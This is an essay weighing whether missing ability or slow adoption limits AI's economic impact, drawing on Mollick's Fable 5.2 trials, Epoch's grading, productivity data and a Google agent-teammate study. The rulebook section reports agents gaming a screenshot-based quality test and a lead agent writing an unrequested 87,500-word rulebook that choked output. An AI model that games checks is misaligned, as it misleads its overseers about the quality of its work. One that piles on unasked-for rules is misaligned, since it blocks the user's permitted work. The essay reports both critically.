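Epoch removes tasks that AI can do from the test, so "none on any task" is a less harsh result than it sounds. It had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. A model can therefore fail every remaining task while doing more of Epoch's work. The result also comes from one small organisation with demanding standards. But the graders do this work for a living, so their verdict is better evidence about expert-level ability than a set of puzzles.

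### "Almost" AGI

Mollick returned to his label in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* on 9 November 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. This time he defined AGI, as an AI that equals most human experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer (Mollick, 2026). He deliberately leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and he notes that this excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

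Mollick concluded that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, or Jagged AGI. This is a firmer answer than his "I really don't know" of April 2025, and it is based on the model's ability, whereas the earlier post relied more on effects. It is also slightly odd, because a jagged model could meet a definition based on "most experts" and "most tasks", which already allows for weaknesses. Mollick doesn't call the model fully AGI because he finds weaknesses within many tasks, including ones it otherwise does very well.

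He had used the model before its release and set it a series of projects. In the smallest, he asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. Fable read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the controls, and wrote six games that worked first time, including one about cracking a safe with the knob.

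He then asked Fable for a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of work a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were planning before the work went out to bid. For the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable put its own chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped the project before it launched, partly because he feared it would take customers' money without giving them anything good in return, so the project didn't test whether Fable could run the business it had planned.

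For the third project, Mollick wanted an enjoyable version of a European literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading. The finished website covers all 35 major works on Auden's list and annotates poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Mollick thinks people would have needed months to make it. He checked the site, partly with other AIs, and found no major errors.

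Getting there took several rounds of complaints. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course with tests, which he called "a brutal slog through the most boring webpages". The next was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, Fable wrote confident readings without checking what Auden had said on the subject. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after he pointed it out.

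For original research, Mollick told Fable to find an open empirical question in entrepreneurship. According to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, the result seemed on first reading better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student. It was also 182 pages long, because Fable had answered every criticism by adding another analysis and had cut nothing.

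### The rulebook

Mollick's largest project had Fable direct teams of AI agents to build three-dimensional worlds entirely out of code. The teams made 328 worlds in the first two days, including a denim valley with a mile-long zip. By the tenth day, a lead agent was running 28 teams. Fable estimated that the whole project took about 25,000 agent jobs, most of them small tasks such as scoring one picture.

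The quality varied, and the teams kept having the same ideas. Three of them independently built a cyclone of animals, one with reindeer, one with manta rays and one with storks. So Mollick told them to stop making new worlds and polish the ones they had.

The agents turned "polish" into a test in which a revised world had to beat the old version on 12 fixed screenshots, with AI judges voting blind. The teams soon learned to fix only what showed in those screenshots. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning there was a rulebook of 84 sections that Mollick had never asked for. The agents added a rule for each new problem and never removed any. After 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and about 87,500 words, the length of a novel, and just reading it used up a good part of an agent's working memory.

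A new world now needed approval for its concept, a review by three AI judges and a check of its code against the entire book, which took about a day. Output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. Mollick then had Fable set up a separate team of agents as outside consultants. Their report was too long and dense for him to read closely, but output rose to more than 30 worlds a day with most of the quality checks still in place.

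Mollick concludes that the gaps now lie in taste, judgement and knowing when to stop. According to 新智元, nearly every project had built-in critics, fact-checkers or judges that found and fixed faults. None of them asked whether the work had become too long, too repetitive or no fun, so Mollick had to do that himself. He thinks a large part of expertise is knowing when your own work isn't good enough. He takes some of the blame for the rulebook because it grew out of his vague instruction. He also points out that if building a bureaucracy ruled out general intelligence, many people wouldn't qualify as generally intelligent either.

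These are again one user's demonstrations, on projects he picked, with early access to the model. Taste is especially hard to check this way, because the same person sets the task and decides whether the result is dull. The rulebook is stronger evidence, since the drop in output doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Epoch's graders saw something similar in other models, which produced a cluttered chart and an experiment in which the model mistook its own error for a discovery. But Mollick goes too far in saying that the jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors". Two weeks later, Kelly and colleagues showed that the best models still miscount objects and misread signs often enough to matter to anyone who needs the right answer every time.

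In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Downes (2026), who writes about online learning, found the post a convincing demonstration if Mollick was honest, which Downes thought a fair assumption. He couldn't check for himself because he couldn't afford more than a few minutes of Fable. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the research paper "actually interesting and useful", but thought Fable 5.2 was no better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. He still preferred Opus for editing, so even the newest model's advantage over Opus is uneven.

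### Why an AI might not notice its own mistakes

One explanation for these gaps is that people rarely write down the thinking that would fill them. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI improves fastest where training data and tests are plentiful. Text records what people conclude, but much less of how they noticed something going wrong and changed course. The researchers call such missing abilities "cognitive dark matter" and include metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, among them.

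Their example is a small chess app for practising checkmates in a single move, which they asked leading models of late 2025 to build. The models wrote competent code for the board and the pieces, but filled the app with impossible positions. The app already contained a chess library that could have checked the positions, but the model they watched didn't use it, even after repeated failures. The researchers expect developers to fix that fault, so they also looked for one that has persisted across generations of models.

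They found it in how success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-4 could complete tasks that take a person about 4 minutes half the time. For Anthropic's Mythos the figure is 16 hours, 240 times as long. But for both models, and those in between, the tasks they complete 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as the ones they complete half the time, or roughly 3 hours for Mythos. For people the ratio is about one twenty-fifth, so someone who is 80% reliable on 3-hour tasks would still finish a task of about 80 hours half the time. Mineault and colleagues think people do better on long tasks because they catch and recover from their errors.

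Some of the human advantage may be a statistical effect, since pooling strong and weak workers also makes success fall off more slowly. The steady ratio for AI is harder to dismiss. Gans's model predicts a similar result from scale, a large improvement in level with little change in shape. As a remedy, Mineault and colleagues propose better training data, specifically records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken reasoning and brain activity. But large collections of these records barely exist for the abilities they consider missing.

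## Does slow adoption or missing ability limit AI's impact?

Even if developers fixed every weakness that Epoch's graders and Mollick found, companies would still have to buy the model, learn to trust it and rearrange their work around it, which could take much longer than building it did. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, a far better model will still change the economy slowly. But companies may be holding back because the models still can't do enough of the job, in which case a better model could change the economy quickly.

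### From invention to reorganisation

*AI as Normal Technology*, the essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that Mollick's wording echoed, makes the fullest case for slow change. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to spread as those did, in stages that each have their own limit on speed.

Someone has to turn an invention, such as a new language model, into a product. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a research tool for lawyers. Law firms then have to adopt the tool, and finally change how they work to get its full benefit. A firm that bills by the hour, for instance, may need new prices and another way to train the junior lawyers who used to do the searching. An AI lab can speed up invention by spending more, but it has little control over the changes in how firms work, which Narayanan and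 Kapoor expect to take decades.

Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories around the flow of production. Narayanan also uses this example in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference.

The precedent has limits, because software needs no new building and slow adoption at first doesn't rule out fast adoption later. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens raises the second point as an objection, arguing that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

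### Half a percentage point a year

Cowen thought highly of o3 but did not expect rapid economic growth. In *My excellent Conversation with Jack Clark* (Cowen, 2025), he told Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that his best estimate was an extra "half a percentage point of growth a year", with five percent as his upper bound. He put average US growth at about 2.2% and called the forecasts of 20% or 30% that he often heard "absurd". Clark expected growth of 3% to 5%.

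TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), a machine-written summary of an interview he gave that July, gives the figure as half a point of extra growth "per quarter", or about two points a year. This is probably a mistake, since Cowen himself said "a year" in May. Even half a point a year would leave the economy about 16% larger after 30 years than it would otherwise have been.

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen argues that sectors whose productivity grows slowly tend to become a larger share of the economy, and that many of them, including much of government, will be slow to use AI well. He once told an AI enthusiast that attending a university Faculty Senate meeting would settle the argument. In Sana Labs' interview *Tyler Cowen*, he guesses that perhaps half the economy is this sluggish, and says start-ups will often have to displace the old institutions, which can take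 a generation. He also recalls that better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a percentage point in the late 1990s, a precedent for his AI forecast.

Change could also come faster than established firms would like if new firms drive them out, a process called "Schumpeterian displacement". Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that AI which improves itself won't necessarily spread at an ever-increasing rate. But a bank that takes 20 years to reorganise may be driven out before it finishes if a competitor uses AI from the start.

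### Nine fast steps and one slow one

Jaggedness connects slow adoption and missing ability as explanations for AI's limited impact. In *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025), Mollick argues that a single weakness, which he calls a bottleneck, can stop a very capable AI from taking over a task.

Mollick's best example is a project that used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, the thorough surveys of medical evidence that doctors rely on. The AI screened more than 146,000 citations, extracted the data and ran the statistics. It did about 12 years of human work in two days and was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. Those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, yet someone who knew how such research works still had to deal with them.

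For example, a project might have ten steps that each take a person an hour. If AI makes nine of them ten times faster, those nine take 54 minutes in total. The tenth still takes an hour, so the project takes 1.9 hours, which is about five times faster rather than ten.

| | Time for the project | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10 hours | none |
| Nine steps 10 times faster | 1.9 hours | 5.3 times |
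| Nine steps 100 times faster | 1.09 hours | 9.2 times |
| All ten steps 10 times faster | 1 hour | 10 times |
| All ten steps 100 times faster | 6 minutes | 100 times |

Programmers call this Amdahl's law. If the tenth step stays the same, even infinitely fast AI on the other nine can't make the project more than ten times faster. Once those nine steps are 100 times faster, speeding them up further barely helps the user, but a lab that speeds up the tenth step by the same factor cuts the project from over an hour to six minutes.

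Mollick calls such a last step a "reverse salient", a term he takes from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for the one problem that holds back the rest of a system. He thinks AI labs concentrate on these problems, so users should expect sudden improvements. For example, AI could already summarise a book well enough for a slide deck, but it had to build the slides with code, and they looked dull. The decks improved at once when Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image model that could draw each slide as a picture with readable text.

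AI labs can't fix every slow step. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but researchers running clinical trials still have to recruit patients, dose them and wait for results. The US drug regulator still requires people to review the applications. If the tenth step is like these, the project will still take about an hour however good the models become.

Jaggedness also adds checking time that the table leaves out. A user who can't tell which of the nine fast steps has gone wrong has to check them all. If each check takes 15 minutes, the 1.9-hour project takes 4.15 hours, and the gain drops to 2.4 times. A firm that held back for that reason would look like a slow adopter in a survey, though it would be responding sensibly to a fault in the product.

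### "I think this is cope"

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel believes that people use slow adoption as an excuse for what AI models can't do. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes's question about how skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy straight away, and argues that an AI with the same abilities should be able to do so too.

An AI that could really replace knowledge workers should be easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. Hiring a person is risky because employers can't easily tell who is good, but a company could run another copy of an AI it had already tested. Companies hire people all the time despite the trouble, and knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel estimated that the AI labs' revenue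 was about 10,000 times too small for a product that could really replace those workers.

He thinks the models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. But the next lab prepares its slides differently, and every job contains many small tasks like this. People are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each task they learn.

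In Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh on slow AI take-off* (2025), Patel reports spending over a hundred hours on AI tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts and find clips worth posting. He rated the models five out of ten at such tasks. By February 2026 he gave them perhaps seven out of ten for choosing clips, but he still hired people because he couldn't teach a model to get better at the work as he could an employee. His operation is small and he is enthusiastic, so bureaucracy can't explain his result.

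The best reply came that same month from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei used the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer can start using it almost at once, yet individual developers and young start-ups adopt it many months earlier than large companies do. A large company has to get it through legal, security and compliance checks, and its leaders have to justify the cost and plan how to introduce it to perhaps 3,000 developers. Since everyone gets the same product, its abilities alone can't explain the delay.

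Amodei sells Claude Code, so he has a reason to blame his customers' procedures instead of his product. His comparison is still good, but it shows a delay of months, not decades. He expected AI to spread "fast, but not infinitely fast", and thought large revenues might follow very powerful AI by one or two years, or possibly five. He also told Patel that he didn't believe "we're basically at AGI", so he accepted that the models still lacked something. His hunch was that they would have it within one to three years.

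Patel's comparison with immigrants also has weaknesses. Even highly skilled immigrants can't always start work at once, since a foreign surgeon, for example, may have to requalify first. Employers, courts and insurers also know how to deal with a surgeon's mistakes, but have no such experience with an AI's. But Patel is right that delays in adopting a true equivalent of a human worker would be much easier to overcome than delays in adopting the tools he was using. His argument is mostly about an AI that did not yet exist, and is compatible with firms being slow to adopt the ones that did.

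### Fast teams in ordinary companies

The national figures do not show a boom. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. This is some evidence against a sudden transformation, but it doesn't show why one hasn't happened, because slow adoption and missing ability would both result in ordinary growth. Cowen's half a point could also be part of the 2.1% without anyone being able to detect it.

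Adoption was not slow at the Mayo Clinic, which was using more than 250 AI models by mid-2025, mostly in radiology, according to the magazine Prospect. It also had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Reluctance to try AI can't explain the increase. More likely, the models did parts of the job while demand for the rest grew.

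Adoption has gone furthest in software. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall work by 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. That is modest for a company where some engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. Amodei attributed this gap to Amdahl's law, under which the steps that remain slow limit the overall speedup.

Patel asked him about a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on projects they knew well, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. They thought AI made them faster, but they took 19% longer with it. TBPN Digest reports that Cowen dismissed the trial because it had only 16 data points and only one participant had used such tools before. The first objection is too harsh, because the researchers randomised 246 separate tasks. But the tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence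 about the models of late 2026. The trial still shows that people can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds them up, which is a reason to be cautious about the reports Mollick collected.

In September 2026, Mollick (2026) argued in *The Overhang* that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were already good enough to transform large parts of the economy, but that people were barely using what they could do. He calls the gap between what models can do and how almost everyone uses them the capability overhang. For example, he had Fable 5.1 reconstruct the library of the Italian writer Umberto Eco in 3D from videos, photographs and two catalogues. It placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots and marked each as certain, a guess or unknown.

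But Mollick chose the projects, knew the subjects well enough to see mistakes, and asked for second versions. He writes that the models can "reliably" do weeks of human work when someone guides them properly, which is a large condition. When Epoch AI gave the same two models tasks from its own work a month later, it would have rejected or sent back every piece. So part of the apparent overhang is work that the models can do only with an expert guiding them, and there aren't enough experts for every task.

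On 30 November, Mollick (2026) reported in *The Organizational AI Gap* what he was hearing from executives at companies that had adopted AI aggressively. In almost every company, a few teams of two or three people had become 10 to 100 times more productive than a year before, but the company as a whole had seen no boom. The small teams were intruding on the work of legal, marketing and sales departments and setting off bitter internal fights.

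Mollick gives no data for these figures, and they come second-hand from executives, who may have been judging by how fast work felt. Even if the figures are accurate, they are compatible with ordinary growth. In a company of 10,000 people with three such teams of three, a tenfold increase in those nine people's productivity would add the output of 81 workers, less than 1% of the total. A hundredfold increase would add almost 9%, which would be hard to miss, but only if the rest of the company could use everything they produced. A team that writes a hundred times as many contracts doesn't help much if the legal department still reads them at the old speed.

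Mollick's explanation is that AI is still a "single-player" technology. One person works with one AI, or directs many agents, so a company that gives 10,000 people an AI has 10,000 private accounts and no advantage as an organisation. He also blames the models, which he thinks are still very jagged at working with groups, so reorganising may not be enough.

### An AI on the team

Mollick originally doubted that diffusion would be slow because agents might navigate human systems on their own. Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, tried something close to this inside their own company. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* describes an agent that joined more than 20 teams over five months. It had its own account and could get the same access as a human colleague. It could read team chats and documents, file bugs, schedule meetings and message people without being asked.

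The researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, deliberately including both fans and critics. They did not measure productivity. Mollick says the agent "got a lot of work done", but the people interviewed were more divided. One called it a "lifesaver", and others had learned to ignore it.

It did have successes. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, which a tech lead then approved. It traced a bug by a route that one user thought no human would have tried. It also politely moved two people's long conversation out of a channel with 1,500 members.

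Its mistakes were often social. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When someone asked about a poster's progress, it shared a link to a draft that the owner didn't want anyone to see yet. Many developers lost time to false alarms one morning because it had filled documents with comments about contradictions that were only differences between older and newer versions. It took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately objected to the tone. During a lively debate, it offered to arrange a meeting that nobody wanted.

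Patel's test, which compares the agent with a capable new employee given the same access, helps show whether the agent or the workplace was at fault. A new employee might misjudge one joke, but probably wouldn't tag a vice-president 16 times or repeatedly mistake old drafts for errors. Those failures look like missing ability. They also fit the jagged pattern, since the same agent could be excellent at debugging. One participant said such extremes rarely occur together in a person, which made it hard to know how far to trust the agent.

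Other problems would have troubled a person too. One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people. Office software had no easy way to undo a chain of edits by an agent, because its designers had assumed human users. To protect privacy, the developers had stopped the agent from using what it learned in private conversations when it worked with the group. Some users found this made it less useful, because a good project manager relies on what people say in private. Another participant pointed out that even engineers sometimes can't tell which information they should share widely. These problems required the organisation to change, or at least to decide what it wanted.

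The friendly emojis and praise that irritated some users belong in neither group, because the developers had told the agent to be sociable. Better social behavior would not have removed every objection. Several people felt watched, and some moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent. One noticed that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it and stayed silent.

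This technology company was a favourable place to test Mollick's idea because its own developers were on hand to improve the agent. The agent got into the teams' chats and documents without major reorganisation, as Mollick had suggested an agent might, but it took longer to become useful. Some teams gave it only small, low-risk jobs, as they would a new employee, and planned to allow it more freedom once they trusted it. Qadri and colleagues recommend the same approach to designers. Those teams adopted the agent slowly because it made mistakes, and they would presumably have given it more freedom sooner if it had made fewer.
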